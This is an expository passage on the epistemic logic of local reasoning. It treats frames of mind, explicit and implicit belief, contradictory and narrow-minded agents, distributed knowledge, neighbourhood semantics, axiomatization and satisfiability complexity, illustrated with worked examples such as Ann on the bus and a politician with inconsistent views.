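Ann believes p and p ⇒ q, but she does not believe q, so closure under material implication fails. She does not believe the conjunction p ∧ (p ⇒ q) either, so closure under conjunction also fails. The last two rows show another failure of closure under conjunction. She believes each conditional in a different frame, but she does not believe in either frame that p and q have the same truth value.

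Ann reasons perfectly within a single frame. She believes every valid formula, because a valid formula is true at every world and so it is true throughout any frame. If she believes φ because it is true throughout T1, and φ ⇒ ψ is valid, then ψ is also true throughout T1, so she believes ψ. Her explicit beliefs are therefore still closed under valid implication, and hence under logical equivalence.

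As a result, closure under material implication and closure under conjunction are equivalent in this logic. Suppose an agent's beliefs are closed under material implication, and it believes φ and ψ. Since φ ⇒ (ψ ⇒ (φ ∧ ψ)) is valid, the agent also believes ψ ⇒ (φ ∧ ψ), and therefore φ ∧ ψ. Conversely, if its beliefs are closed under conjunction and it believes φ and φ ⇒ ψ, it believes φ ∧ (φ ⇒ ψ), which validly implies ψ, so it believes ψ. The two properties are independent in the logic of general awareness. For example, if an agent's awareness set contains only p and q, it cannot believe p ∧ q, but its beliefs are trivially closed under material implication because the set contains no conditional.

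Frames are much less useful for modeling the Sudoku solver. If she believes the conjunction of the rules and clues, one of her frames lies inside its truth set, and therefore inside the truth set of the solution, so she believes the solution too. The logic can represent her as stuck only if no single frame combines enough of the rules and clues to determine the solution. That is a strange description of someone who has the whole puzzle in front of her. Local reasoning models failures to combine beliefs, but the solver has combined hers and still has to work out what follows.

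### Contradictory beliefs

Suppose the four worlds are the same, but the agent's frames at every world are {w1, w2} and {w3, w4}. The agent could be the politician, with p as "the government should balance its budget". Then p is true throughout one frame and ¬p throughout the other, so Bp and B¬p are both true. B(p ∧ ¬p) is false because p ∧ ¬p is false at every world and neither frame is empty.

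In a Kripke model, an agent can believe both p and ¬p only when no world is accessible to it, and then it believes every formula. The politician has contradictory beliefs but doesn't believe every formula. He doesn't believe q, for example, since q is false at w2 and at w4.

The usual proof that anything follows from a contradiction first derives p ⇒ q from ¬p, then derives q from p and p ⇒ q. The politician takes the first step, because it needs only one premise and p ⇒ q is true throughout the frame {w3, w4}. He cannot take the second step, because its premises belong to different frames.

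Without seriality, the logic of general awareness also lets an agent hold contradictory explicit beliefs without explicitly believing everything, but in that case the awareness list alone determines what the agent explicitly believes. In the logic of local reasoning, the contradiction arises because the agent has two frames of mind with no world in common.

The same device applies to Kripke's puzzle about Peter, who has heard of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the Polish politician but does not realise that they are the same man. Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent and also believes that he had none. Kovač (2007), in *Contradictions, objects, and belief*, assigns these beliefs to different clusters of worlds. Peter does not believe in either cluster that Paderewski both had and lacked musical talent.

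Kovač also finds a limit to this treatment. If asked, Peter would probably say that the pianist and the politician are different people. Since they are the same man, Peter in effect believes of him that he is not himself. This contradiction is a single sentence with no conjuncts to distribute over separate frames. Kovač therefore adds "appearances", pairs of an object and a name, to the logic. Peter's belief is then consistent as a belief about two appearances, though contradictory as a belief about the man.

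### Can the agent believe a contradiction?

An agent believes p ∧ ¬p exactly when one of its frames is the empty set. Every formula is true throughout the empty set, since it contains no world where the formula could be false. Believing p ∧ ¬p with a nonempty frame would require a world where p ∧ ¬p is true, and no such world exists.

Presentations of the logic differ on whether a frame may be empty. In the journal paper, Fagin and Halpern require every frame to be nonempty, so B(p ∧ ¬p) is unsatisfiable. The later textbook lets a frame be any set of worlds and makes nonemptiness optional. Kovač requires nonemptiness, as the counterpart of seriality in Kripke models. Wansing omits the requirement when defining the structures, but reports a logic for explicit belief that includes the principle that nobody believes a contradiction, which depends on nonemptiness.

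This requirement applies to each frame and is separate from the requirement that the collection 𝒞(s) be nonempty. If 𝒞(s) were empty, the agent would have no frames at s and would believe nothing there, not even p ∨ ¬p.

There are good reasons to prefer the stricter definition, which excludes the empty frame. People often receive contradictory information from two sources without noticing, but it is harder to imagine someone who sincerely holds the single sentence p ∧ ¬p. Allowing the empty frame also models such a person poorly, because an agent who has one at a world believes every formula there, whatever its other frames are. The logic therefore cannot represent someone who believes one contradiction but not everything else.

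Frege is therefore as hard to represent here as he was with awareness sets. He comes out as not believing Law V if frames must be nonempty, and as believing both Law V and 0 = 1 if they may be empty. Awareness sets could at least block the belief that 0 = 1 by omitting that sentence, but local reasoning has no such sets. Frames could represent someone who held several jointly inconsistent axioms, provided that he never held all of them in the same frame.

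### Conditions on frames

A modeller can give explicit belief further properties by restricting the collections, much as conditions on the accessibility relation do in Kripke models.

**Truth.** If every world s belongs to every frame in 𝒞(s), then Bφ ⇒ φ is valid, because any frame in 𝒞(s) inside the truth set of φ contains s. Wansing gives this as the condition for belief that is always true. The condition excludes contradictory beliefs, since φ and ¬φ cannot both be true at s, but it does not make the agent combine what it knows from different frames. Suppose Ann has both frames at w1, only T1 at w2, and only T2 at w3 and w4. Each world now belongs to every frame she has there, so she has only true beliefs, but at w1 she still believes p and p ⇒ q without believing q.

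**Positive introspection.** The principle Bφ ⇒ BBφ is valid if every frame T in 𝒞(s) also belongs to 𝒞(t) for each world t in T. In each frame of mind, the agent then considers it possible that it is in that frame of mind. To see why this is enough, suppose Bφ is true at s because φ is true throughout some frame T in 𝒞(s). Since T also belongs to 𝒞(t) for each t in T, Bφ is true throughout T, and so BBφ is true at s.

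Kovač uses a weaker condition. For each frame T in 𝒞(s) there must be some frame T′ in 𝒞(s), possibly a different one, such that T belongs to 𝒞(t) for every t in T′. The agent can then recognise in one frame of mind what it believes in another.

**Negative introspection.** The principle ¬Bφ ⇒ B¬Bφ is valid if 𝒞(t) ⊆ 𝒞(s) for every frame T in 𝒞(s) and every t in T. Suppose the agent does not believe φ at s, so no frame in 𝒞(s) lies inside the truth set of φ. Since 𝒞(t) ⊆ 𝒞(s), the agent does not believe φ at t either, and ¬Bφ is true throughout T. The argument uses only one such T, and Kovač accordingly requires only that 𝒞(s) contain at least one. The all-truthful version of Ann fails the condition. At w2 she does not believe p ⇒ q, but she cannot rule out w1, where she does believe it, so she does not believe that she doesn't believe it.

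Both introspection conditions, in their stronger and weaker forms, are sufficient but not necessary. The first version of Ann, with T1 and T2 at every world, satisfies them all. Adding the set of all four worlds as a frame at w1 only doesn't change her beliefs, because any formula true throughout all four worlds is already true throughout T1. Both principles therefore still hold in the model. But the new frame contains w2, and 𝒞(w2) does not contain the new frame, so the conditions for positive introspection fail. Those for negative introspection fail at w2, because both of her frames there contain w1, where she has a frame that she lacks at w2. This is possible because the conditions depend on which frames are in the collection, while belief depends only on which truth sets have a frame inside them.

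Explicit belief is again closed under material implication if, for any two frames T and U in 𝒞(s), some frame in 𝒞(s) lies inside their intersection. In that frame, the agent puts together what it believes in T and in U. If φ is true throughout T and φ ⇒ ψ is true throughout U, then both are true throughout that frame, and so is ψ. For Ann, the intersection of T1 and T2 is {w1}. Once she has {w1} as a frame, she believes that the museum is shut, so she can get off the bus.

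That remedy isn't available to the politician, because his two frames have no world in common, so only the empty set lies inside both. If frames must be nonempty, he can't satisfy the condition, and if they may be empty, satisfying it makes him believe everything.

The condition also removes most of the benefit of using frames. If 𝒞(s) is finite, applying the condition repeatedly yields a frame contained in all the others, and the agent believes exactly what is true throughout that smallest frame. The agent is then an ordinary Kripke agent and fully omniscient again. *Complexity results for logics of local reasoning and inconsistent belief* (2005) investigates intermediate positions through an infinite hierarchy of logics that replace closure under conjunction with progressively weaker versions.

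### Narrow-minded agents

Because the first version of Ann has the same frames at every world, the formula Bp ∧ B(p ⇒ q) ∧ ¬Bq is true at every world, and so she believes it. In other words, she believes that she believes it is Monday, that she believes the museum is shut if it is Monday, and that she does not believe the museum is shut. The politician likewise believes that he believes both p and ¬p. Few people in these situations would describe themselves this way.

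In each frame of mind, a narrow-minded agent refuses to admit that it is ever in another. Formally, if T is a frame in 𝒞(s) and t is a world in T, then T is the only frame in 𝒞(t).

The politician becomes narrow-minded if we add a fifth world, w0, as the actual one. At w0 he has both frames, {w1, w2} and {w3, w4}, and still believes p and believes ¬p. At w1 and w2 he has only the first frame, so he believes p but not ¬p. At w3 and w4 he has only the second, so he believes ¬p but not p. Hence Bp ∧ B¬p is false at every world in either frame, so he believes that he does not hold both beliefs.

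If T is a frame of mind of a narrow-minded agent, then T is the agent's only frame at every world t in T. If the agent believed both φ and ¬φ at t, both would be true throughout T, including at t, which is impossible. The formula B¬(Bφ ∧ B¬φ) is therefore valid for narrow-minded agents, which means they believe they are consistent. They can still be inconsistent, because Bφ ∧ B¬φ is satisfiable.

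It also believes that it is a perfect reasoner, because the following formula is valid for narrow-minded agents:

B((Bφ ∧ B(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ Bψ)

At each world t in T, the agent's only frame is T. If φ and φ ⇒ ψ are both true throughout T, then ψ is too, so the conditional inside the outer brackets is true at t.

The textbook's main text brackets the formula differently, as B(Bφ ∧ B(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ Bψ, and the version above appears only in an exercise at the end of the chapter. The main text's formula means that if the agent believes, in a single frame, that it believes both φ and φ ⇒ ψ, then it believes ψ. This is also valid for narrow-minded agents, but it is not about the agent's opinion of its own reasoning. The first version of Ann shows that it can fail for agents who are not narrow-minded, because she believes that she believes p and p ⇒ q, but she does not believe q.

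Narrow-minded agents satisfy both of the stronger introspection conditions, because for every frame T in 𝒞(s) and every world t in T, the only frame in 𝒞(t) is T. The politician at w0 still has a false belief about his own beliefs. He believes p, and by positive introspection he believes that he believes it, but in his other frame he believes that he does not believe p. Introspection guarantees that an agent has the correct belief about its own beliefs, but it doesn't prevent the agent from also having the incorrect one.

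Narrow-mindedness also prevents two different frames in 𝒞(s) from sharing a world t, because 𝒞(t) would have to contain only the first frame and also only the second. Ann's original frames share w1, so a narrow-minded Ann needs two copies of that world. The facts about the date and the museum are the same in both copies, but Ann's frame of mind is different.

A narrow-minded agent with more than one frame at the actual world s does not consider s possible in any of them, because if s belonged to a frame T in 𝒞(s), T would be the agent's only frame at s. This fits the description, since in each frame the agent mistakes that frame for its only one. Narrow-mindedness therefore cannot be combined with the truth condition unless the agent has a single frame at each world, and such an agent is logically omniscient.

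## Doxastic alternatives: how implicit belief pools the frames

Ann is still on the bus, but her two frames of mind together imply that she should get off. In the logic of local reasoning, an agent implicitly believes whatever follows from combining her frames of mind.

### The clause for implicit belief

The agent's doxastic alternatives at a world s are the worlds that belong to every frame in 𝒞(s), so they form the intersection of its frames. Fagin and Halpern's clause for L, as Lorini restates it in *In Praise of Belief Bases* (2018), is:

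Lφ is true at s when φ is true at every doxastic alternative at s.

Ann's frames, {w1, w2} and {w1, w3, w4}, share only w1. Since q is true at w1, Lq is true, although Bq is false.

Explicit belief implies implicit belief. If Bφ is true at s, then φ is true throughout some frame T in 𝒞(s). Every alternative belongs to all the frames, including T, so φ is true at every alternative.

L is an ordinary Kripke operator, with t accessible from s when t belongs to every frame in 𝒞(s). L therefore has every form of logical omniscience, including closure under conjunction and material implication. B lacks these two closure properties because two explicit beliefs may depend on different frames, while all implicit beliefs depend on the same set of worlds.

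Exercises in the textbook describe implicit belief as what the agent would know after pooling the information in its frames. This is slightly wrong, because pooling would change some of the facts that the beliefs are about. Ann does not explicitly believe at any world that the museum is shut, so q ∧ ¬Bq is true at w1. She therefore implicitly believes "the museum is shut and I do not believe it". If she pooled her frames, she would believe that the museum is shut, and the sentence would be false. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) makes the same point about groups, where what counts is what the members could discover to have been true before they shared their information.

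### Frames with no world in common

The politician's frames are {w1, w2}, where the government should balance its budget, and {w3, w4}, where it should not. No world belongs to both, so he has no doxastic alternatives. He therefore implicitly believes every formula, including q, ¬q and p ∧ ¬p. Fagin and Halpern accept this result. They require each frame to be nonempty but allow the intersection to be empty. This one conflict would make him implicitly believe everything, however many other frames he had on subjects where his beliefs agree.

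An agent can implicitly believe everything even when no two of his explicit beliefs contradict each other. Suppose the politician believes in one frame that taxes can stay as they are, in another that spending can stay as it is, and in a third that the deficit will fall. Suppose also that the model has three worlds, that a different two of these claims are true at each, and that each frame contains exactly the worlds where its claim is true. Any two frames then share a world, so he never explicitly believes both a formula and its negation. But no world belongs to all three frames, so he implicitly believes everything.

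Two different frames of a narrow-minded agent never share a world, so any such agent with more than one frame implicitly believes every formula. This includes the narrow-minded version of Ann. Her beliefs about the date and the museum are consistent, but her beliefs about her own beliefs are not, because in one frame she believes that she believes it is Monday, and in the other she believes that she does not believe this.

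All this makes it hard to read L as a kind of belief. Lorini reports that logicians agree that any reasonable notion of implicit belief must be closed under material implication and must never include belief in both φ and ¬φ. L meets only the first requirement. It is easier to read as a record of what follows from the agent's combined beliefs, since in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. But that record is useless for working out what the politician's views commit him to on some other subject. Lorini's own logic, which derives the alternatives from stored sentences, meets both requirements by excluding agents whose explicit beliefs cannot all be true, such as the politician.

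Any definition of L that keeps the politician from implicitly believing a contradiction must give up one of two assumptions, either that explicit beliefs are always implicit beliefs or that implicit belief is closed under conjunction. The politician explicitly believes p and ¬p. By the first assumption, he also implicitly believes both, and by the second, he then implicitly believes p ∧ ¬p.

*Variations on distributed belief* (Lindqvist, Velázquez-Quesada and Ågotnes, 2024) proposes two notions that do this for groups of agents. Both use maximally consistent subgroups, whose members have compatible beliefs and which can't take in anyone else from the group without a conflict. A group cautiously believes whatever every such subgroup believes after pooling its members' information, and boldly believes whatever at least one of them does.

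The idea carries over to frames. Suppose the politician has a third frame, {w1, w3}, in which he believes q, and let q now be "there is an election next year". This frame is compatible with each of the other two, so there are two maximal combinations, whose intersections are {w1} and {w3}. On the cautious notion, he implicitly believes q but has no implicit view about the budget, although he explicitly believes both that the government should balance it and that it should not. On the bold notion, he implicitly believes p ∧ q and also ¬p ∧ q, but not the conjunction of the two. The cautious notion gives up the principle that explicit beliefs are implicit beliefs, and the bold notion gives up closure under conjunction. The cautious notion seems more useful for working out what he is committed to, because it leaves out the conflicting beliefs and keeps the rest.

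### Frames compared with members of a group

Intersection, which combines Ann's frames, is also the standard way to combine the knowledge of several agents. In an example from *A Model for Knowledge*, two players each hold one of three cards, A, B and C. If player 1 holds A and player 2 holds B, then player 1 considers the deals (A, B) and (A, C) possible, and player 2 considers (A, B) and (C, B) possible. Only (A, B) is on both lists, so the players have distributed knowledge of the deal, though neither knows it alone.

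According to *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed* (van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer, 1995), the group notion was first called "implicit knowledge", and "distributed knowledge" became the preferred term because "implicit" already had its own meaning in logics of belief.

Frames differ from the members of a group in two ways, one of which concerns truth. Anyone who knows something counts the actual world as possible, so the actual world always survives the intersection and a group's distributed knowledge is always consistent. Believers may rule out the actual world, so their distributed belief can be inconsistent. Ågotnes and Wáng (2020) point out that a group's distributed belief need not be both consistent and introspective, even when every member's beliefs are. Intersection preserves introspection but not always consistency.

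The other difference is that a member of a group is the same agent at every world, so a formula can express what player 1 knows about what player 2 knows. Frames are just sets in the collection 𝒞(s), and the model doesn't link a frame at s to a particular frame at t. The logic therefore cannot express what Ann believes, in the frame where she plans her week, about what she believes in the frame where she thinks about museums.

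The textbook mentions, but does not develop, two other ways of combining frames, both stronger than explicit belief. An agent might count as believing φ only if φ is true at every world in all its frames, or only if φ is common knowledge among the frames. Common knowledge in a group means that everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on. For frames, φ would have to be true at every world the agent can reach in one or more steps, where each step goes from a world to a member of one of the agent's frames at that world. The table applies all four notions to Ann.

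| Notion | Worlds where φ must be true | p (it is Monday) | q (the museum is shut) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common among the frames | all reachable worlds | no | no |
| Believed in all frames | the union of the frames | no | no |
| Explicit belief (B) | at least one whole frame | yes | no |
| Implicit belief (L) | the intersection of the frames | yes | yes |

Each notion in the table implies the one below it. The top two agree for Ann because her frames together cover the whole model, but they differ for the version of her that has only true beliefs. In that version, her only frame at w2 is {w1, w2}, so she believes p in all her frames there. But at w1 she also has the frame {w1, w3, w4}, so from w2 she can reach w3 through w1. Since p is false at w3, p is not common among her frames at w2.

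### Does implicit belief follow from explicit belief?

Levesque described an implicit belief as one that follows from what the agent believes. This description only partly fits L. All the agent's explicit beliefs are true at every alternative, so whatever follows from them is also true there, and the agent implicitly believes it. But an agent can also have implicit beliefs that do not follow from its explicit ones.

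In a model with four worlds, p and q are both true at a and a′, only p is true at b, and only q is true at c. At every world the agent has the frames {a, b} and {a′, c}, so it explicitly believes p in the first frame and q in the second.

The worlds a and a′ agree on every formula. They agree on the primitive propositions, and ¬ and ∧ cannot introduce a difference. Neither can B or L, because the agent has the same frames at every world, so Bφ and Lφ each have the same truth value at all four worlds. Each explicit belief is true throughout one of the frames, so it is true at a or a′, and therefore at a, since the two worlds agree. The agent's explicit beliefs are thus all true at a, and they do not entail ¬p. But the two frames have no world in common, so the agent implicitly believes every formula, including ¬p.

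The two frames must conflict on something, since one includes a and excludes a′ while the other does the reverse. Suppose a coin lies heads up at a and b and tails up at a′ and c, and the language has no letter for the coin. The agent is then sure of heads in one frame and sure of tails in the other, but no formula can express the conflict. If the modeller adds a letter r for "the coin lies heads up", the agent explicitly believes both r and ¬r, and everything it implicitly believes then follows from its explicit beliefs.

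Replacing a′ with a in the second frame also removes the conflict, because the frames {a, b} and {a, c} share a. The agent no longer implicitly believes ¬p, yet no formula without L changes its truth value at a, b or c, so L cannot be defined in terms of B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Philosophical Aspects of Multi-Modal Logic* uses a similar pair of models to show that distributed knowledge cannot be defined in terms of what the individual agents know.

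Van der Hoek and colleagues found the corresponding gap for groups. In their motivating example, one scientist has proved a lemma, another has proved a second, and a third has proved that the two together imply P ≠ NP. If the three met, they could work out the conclusion. Van der Hoek and colleagues take this to be the point of group knowledge and propose a principle of full communication, under which whatever a group knows must follow from formulas its members know.

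Intersection violates the principle, as a small example in Roelofsen's *Exploring Logical Perspectives on Distributed Information and its Dynamics* (2005) shows. In the example, p is true at u1 and u2 and false at v1 and v2. At u1 one agent considers u1 and v1 possible, and the other considers u1 and v2 possible. Only u1 is possible for both, so p is distributed knowledge. The accessibility relations make v1 and v2 agree on every formula about what the two agents know, so both agents know exactly the same formulas at u1, and p is not one of them. Neither can tell the other anything new, even though p is distributed knowledge. Because this is knowledge, both agents still consider u1 possible, so the group does not end up knowing everything, unlike the agent with the coin.

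Galimullin and Kuijer say that intersection and full communication appeal to different intuitions about how agents share information, and they do not take sides. Under full communication, agents can only exchange formulas, while under intersection they might point at the worlds they rule out, merge their databases or perform a "Vulcan mind-meld". Intersection is easier to defend for one agent's frames than for a group, because a person need not put a belief into words to bring it from one frame of mind into another. But this defense requires giving up Levesque's description, since the agent may pool information that it could not state.

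### When the two agree

If the agent has finitely many frames at s and each is the truth set of some formula, then the agent implicitly believes exactly what follows from its explicit beliefs. Let the frames be the truth sets of τ1, …, τk. The agent explicitly believes each of these formulas. If it implicitly believes ψ, then ψ is true wherever τ1, …, τk are all true, so the formula (τ1 ∧ … ∧ τk) ⇒ ψ is true at every world of the model. This conditional is therefore true throughout every frame, so the agent explicitly believes it, and ψ follows from it together with τ1, …, τk.

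Ann meets the condition because her frames are the truth sets of p and p ⇒ q, and so does the politician, whose frames are the truth sets of p and ¬p. The agent with the coin meets it only once the language has a letter for the coin. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because an agent with a single frame has the same explicit and implicit beliefs whether or not that frame is the truth set of any formula.

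For groups, van der Hoek and colleagues prove that the match holds in every finite model where, for any two worlds, some formula is true at one and false at the other. In such a model every set of worlds is the truth set of a formula. For each world, there are formulas that separate it from each of the other worlds, and joining them with "and" gives a formula true only at that world. Joining the formulas for a set's members with "or" gives a formula true at exactly those worlds. The result therefore carries over to frames.

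Roelofsen weakens the requirement. He calls a model tight when each agent considers possible every world compatible with what the agent knows. Similarly, a frame is tight when it contains every world at which everything the agent believes in that frame is true. The frame {a, b} is not tight because it leaves out a′. In a finite model, every tight frame is the truth set of a formula. For each world outside the frame, some formula is true throughout the frame and false at that world, and the conjunction of these formulas is true at exactly the worlds in the frame. Roelofsen also gives an exact condition, that every formula consistent with the members' combined knowledge is true at some world in the intersection. That condition nearly restates the match itself, so tightness is the more useful test.

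The number of frames has to be finite. Suppose there is a world for each possible number of stars, 0, 1, 2 and so on, and for each number n the agent has a frame containing exactly the worlds where "there are more than n stars" is true. Any finite number of the agent's explicit beliefs are true together at a world with enough stars, and a proof uses only finitely many premises, so no contradiction can be proved from these beliefs. But no world has more than n stars for every n, so the frames have an empty intersection and the agent implicitly believes everything.

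## Frames of mind as a neighbourhood semantics

In the logic of local reasoning, explicit belief depends only on which truth sets have a frame inside them. A modeller could therefore replace the frames at each world with a list of the sets of worlds that the agent believes. Neighbourhood semantics uses such lists. Richard Montague and Dana Scott developed it independently around 1970, so it is also called Montague-Scott semantics.

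### Listing propositions

In this semantics a proposition is a set of worlds, namely those where it is true. A neighbourhood structure has the worlds and valuation of a Kripke model, but instead of an accessibility relation it has a list 𝒩(s) of propositions at each world s. The clause for belief is:

Bφ is true at s when the truth set of φ is a member of 𝒩(s).

In neighbourhood semantics, as Van De Putte and Klein (2018) describe it in *Pointwise intersection in neighbourhood modal logic*, one of the sets in the agent's collection must equal a formula's truth set for the agent to believe the formula. With frames of mind, the truth set only has to contain one of those sets.

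Ann believes that it is Monday (p) and that if it is Monday, the museum is shut (p ⇒ q), whether we read {w1, w2} and {w1, w3, w4} correctly as her frames or misread them as a list of propositions. As frames, they also give her the beliefs p ∨ q and p ∨ ¬p, because both formulas are true throughout {w1, w2}. On the misreading, she would not believe p ∨ q, because its truth set, {w1, w2, w3}, is not on the list, and she would not even believe p ∨ ¬p.

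A neighbourhood list can be any collection of sets, including the empty collection. If the only set on the list is {w1}, the agent believes p ∧ q but neither p nor q. Such lists resemble the awareness sets of the logic of general awareness, except that they contain propositions instead of sentences. The sentences p ∧ q and q ∧ p express the same proposition, so an agent who believes one must also believe the other.

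### Turning frames into a list

A local-reasoning structure translates into a neighbourhood structure whose list at each world consists of the agent's frames there and all their supersets. The four worlds in Ann's example have 16 subsets. The eight that leave out w1 contain neither of her frames, so they are not on her list. The table shows the other eight.

| Set of worlds | Formula with this truth set | Frame it contains | On the list? |
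|---|---|---|---|
| {w1} | p ∧ q | none | no |
| {w1, w2} | p | first | yes |
| {w1, w3} | q | none | no |
| {w1, w4} | p ⇔ q | none | no |
| {w1, w2, w3} | p ∨ q | first | yes |
| {w1, w2, w4} | q ⇒ p | first | yes |
| {w1, w3, w4} | p ⇒ q | second | yes |
| all four | p ∨ ¬p | both | yes |

Ann explicitly believes five propositions. She implicitly believes all eight in the table, because w1 is her only doxastic alternative.

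Both structures make the same formulas true at the same worlds. They share a valuation and the rules for ¬ and ∧, so they could differ only on B. In the local-reasoning structure, Bφ is true when the truth set of φ contains a frame. In the neighbourhood structure, Bφ is true when that truth set is on the list, which consists of exactly the sets that contain a frame.

The intersection does not change either. Adding sets cannot enlarge it, and it does not shrink here because every added set contains a frame, and so contains every world that belongs to all the frames. The agent's doxastic alternatives and implicit beliefs therefore stay the same. For the politician, whose frames are {w1, w2} and {w3, w4}, the list has seven propositions. Their intersection is empty, so he still implicitly believes all 16.

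Van De Putte and Klein study an operation that produces Ann's eight implicit beliefs directly from such lists. It pools the beliefs of several agents by intersecting one proposition from each agent's list, for every possible choice. Suppose each of Ann's frames were a separate agent. The first would believe the four supersets of {w1, w2}, and the second the two supersets of {w1, w3, w4}. These form eight pairs, each with a different intersection. For example, p ∨ q from the first and p ⇒ q from the second together give q. Van De Putte and Klein provide complete axioms for this pooling across agents. They leave aside the pooling of one agent's list with itself, which is closer to what implicit belief requires when the model does not say which frame a belief came from.

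Conversely, a neighbourhood list corresponds to some collection of frames if it is nonempty and contains every superset of each of its members, since the listed sets can themselves serve as the frames. If the list is finite, the members that have no smaller member inside them are enough. Ann's list has two of these, which are her original frames. An infinite list may have none. For example, if an agent believes, for every n, that there are more than n stars, each of its frames has a smaller one inside it.

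The list also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for introspection, whereas the conditions on frames are only sufficient. Positive introspection requires that whenever T is on the list at s, the set of worlds whose lists contain T is also on the list at s. If T is the truth set of φ, the set of those worlds is the truth set of Bφ, so the condition amounts to Bφ ⇒ BBφ. Negative introspection requires that whenever T is not on the list at s, the set of worlds whose lists lack T is on the list at s.

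Once Ann had the set of all four worlds as an extra frame at w1, she met neither condition on frames, but her beliefs were still introspective. Her list satisfies both exact conditions because it contains the same five propositions at every world. The set each condition requires is therefore always the set of all four worlds, which is on the list.

### Why frames are not just a special case

Every local-reasoning structure is mathematically equivalent to a neighbourhood structure, but some neighbourhood structures, such as those where the agent does not believe p ∨ ¬p, have no local-reasoning equivalent. The textbook states the equivalence but does not call local reasoning a special case, because the two kinds of structure represent different things. A neighbourhood structure directly specifies which propositions the agent believes, while a local-reasoning structure describes the agent's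 frames of mind, from which the agent's beliefs follow.

Ann's neighbourhood list lacks the proposition that the museum is shut. The frames show why it is missing, because she never considers the date and the opening hours together.

One could object that this is only a matter of interpretation. Logicians do interpret the same mathematics in many ways. Van De Putte and Klein mention one logic in which the sets are propositions the agent has evidence for, and another in which they are propositions some norm requires. In the second, two norms can conflict without making everything obligatory.

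However, the translation also loses information, such as whether Ann believes p in all her frames. Suppose {w1, w2} is her only frame, so she believes p in all her frames. The translation adds three supersets, including the set of all four worlds, and p is not true in all four. If the listed sets were her frames, she would no longer believe p in all of them. There is therefore a good case for the textbook's position. Two collections of frames can describe different states of mind and still produce the same list, and formulas containing only B and L cannot distinguish them.

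### Which principles survive

Each form of logical omniscience corresponds to a condition on the list of believed propositions. In the table, T and U are any sets of worlds.

| Principle | Condition on the list | Neighbourhood | Local reasoning | Kripke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure under logical equivalence | none | holds | holds | holds |
| Closure under valid implication | if T is listed, so is every superset of T | can fail | holds | holds |
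| Belief in valid formulas | the set of all worlds is listed | can fail | holds | holds |
| Closure under conjunction | if T and U are listed, so is their intersection | can fail | can fail | holds |
| Closure under material implication | if T is listed, and so is the set of worlds that are in U or not in T, then U is listed | can fail | can fail | holds |

Closure under logical equivalence holds without any condition on the list, because equivalent formulas have the same truth set and so express the same proposition, which the list either contains or does not.

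A Kripke model becomes a neighbourhood structure when we list, at each world, every superset of the set of accessible worlds. The smallest member of each list is the set of accessible worlds itself. If there are finitely many worlds, any list that satisfies all five principles has a smallest member, and the agent is an ordinary Kripke agent.

This fails with infinitely many worlds, as the agent with beliefs about stars shows. Its frames are nested, so any two of its explicit beliefs are both true throughout the smaller of their two frames, and all five principles hold. For each n, the agent explicitly believes that there are more than n stars, but no world makes all of these claims true. A Kripke agent with the same worlds that believed them all would have no accessible worlds and so would believe everything, whereas the agent with the frames does not explicitly believe any contradiction.

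### The axioms

A proof system is sound if it proves only valid formulas, and complete if it proves all of them. For the logic of local reasoning, with explicit belief as its only belief operator, the textbook gives a sound and complete system with one group of axioms and three rules:

- every instance of a propositional tautology is an axiom;
- from φ and φ ⇒ ψ, infer ψ (modus ponens);
- from φ, infer Bφ (belief in valid formulas);
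- from φ ⇒ ψ, infer Bφ ⇒ Bψ (closure under valid implication).

With several agents, the last two rules apply to each agent's operator separately.

The rules apply only to formulas already proved in the system. The third does not imply that the agent believes everything that is true, and the fourth does not apply to "if it is Monday, the museum is shut", which is true at some worlds and false at others. But (φ ∧ ψ) ⇒ φ is a tautology, so the fourth rule yields B(φ ∧ ψ) ⇒ Bφ, and an agent who believes a conjunction therefore believes each conjunct. The converse, that an agent who believes each conjunct believes the conjunction, is not provable, because every provable formula is valid and Ann is a counterexample.

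The theorem covers structures in which frames may be empty. If every frame must be nonempty, as in Fagin and Halpern's journal paper, ¬B(p ∧ ¬p) becomes valid and has to be added as an axiom.

Small changes to the system give the other two columns of the table. Replacing the last two rules with the single weaker rule "from φ ⇔ ψ, infer Bφ ⇔ Bψ" gives an axiomatization of neighbourhood structures. Adding the axiom (Bφ ∧ B(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ Bψ to the original system gives one of Kripke models.

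### Why reasoning about the agent becomes easier

Deciding whether a formula of the logic is satisfiable is NP-complete, even with many agents. This means that a program can check a solution in polynomial time, and that the problem is as hard as any other with this property. Satisfiability in ordinary propositional logic is also NP-complete. For Kripke models with no conditions on the accessibility relation, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and PSPACE includes all of NP.

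A Kripke agent combines its beliefs. Suppose a formula states that the agent believes φ₁, …, φᵣ and does not believe ψ. In a Kripke model, φ₁, …, φᵣ must all be true at every accessible world, and ψ must be false at at least one of them. The formula is therefore satisfiable only if φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φᵣ ∧ ¬ψ is.

In a local-reasoning structure, each belief can have its own frame. If an agent believes φ₁, φ₂, and so on but not ψ, the frame for each φᵢ must contain a world where φᵢ is true and ψ is false. It is therefore enough to test each φᵢ separately for consistency with ¬ψ.

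The formula Bp ∧ B(p ⇒ q) ∧ ¬Bq describes Ann on the bus. It fails the Kripke test because p ∧ (p ⇒ q) ∧ ¬q is unsatisfiable. Local reasoning only requires that p ∧ ¬q and (p ⇒ q) ∧ ¬q each be satisfiable. The first is true at w2 and the second at w4, so an agent with the frames {w2} and {w4} fits the description. The tests are weaker still in a neighbourhood structure, where q only has to be inequivalent to p and to p ⇒ q.

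When beliefs are nested, the tested formulas may themselves contain B, so each test can lead to further tests. In a Kripke model, each test involves a whole set of subformulas, and the number of such sets grows exponentially with the length of the formula. In a local-reasoning structure, each test involves only two subformulas, and the model can use the same world every time a given pair comes up. Every satisfiable formula therefore has a model whose number of worlds grows no faster than the square of the formula's length. A program can check a model of that size in polynomial time, so satisfiability is in NP. It is also NP-hard, because the language includes propositional logic.

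Vardi's *On the complexity of epistemic reasoning* (1989) studies a range of assumptions about how well agents in neighbourhood structures reason. The complexity is always in NP or PSPACE, and Vardi identifies the ability to combine distinct items of knowledge as what raises it from NP to PSPACE.

### Limiting the number of frames

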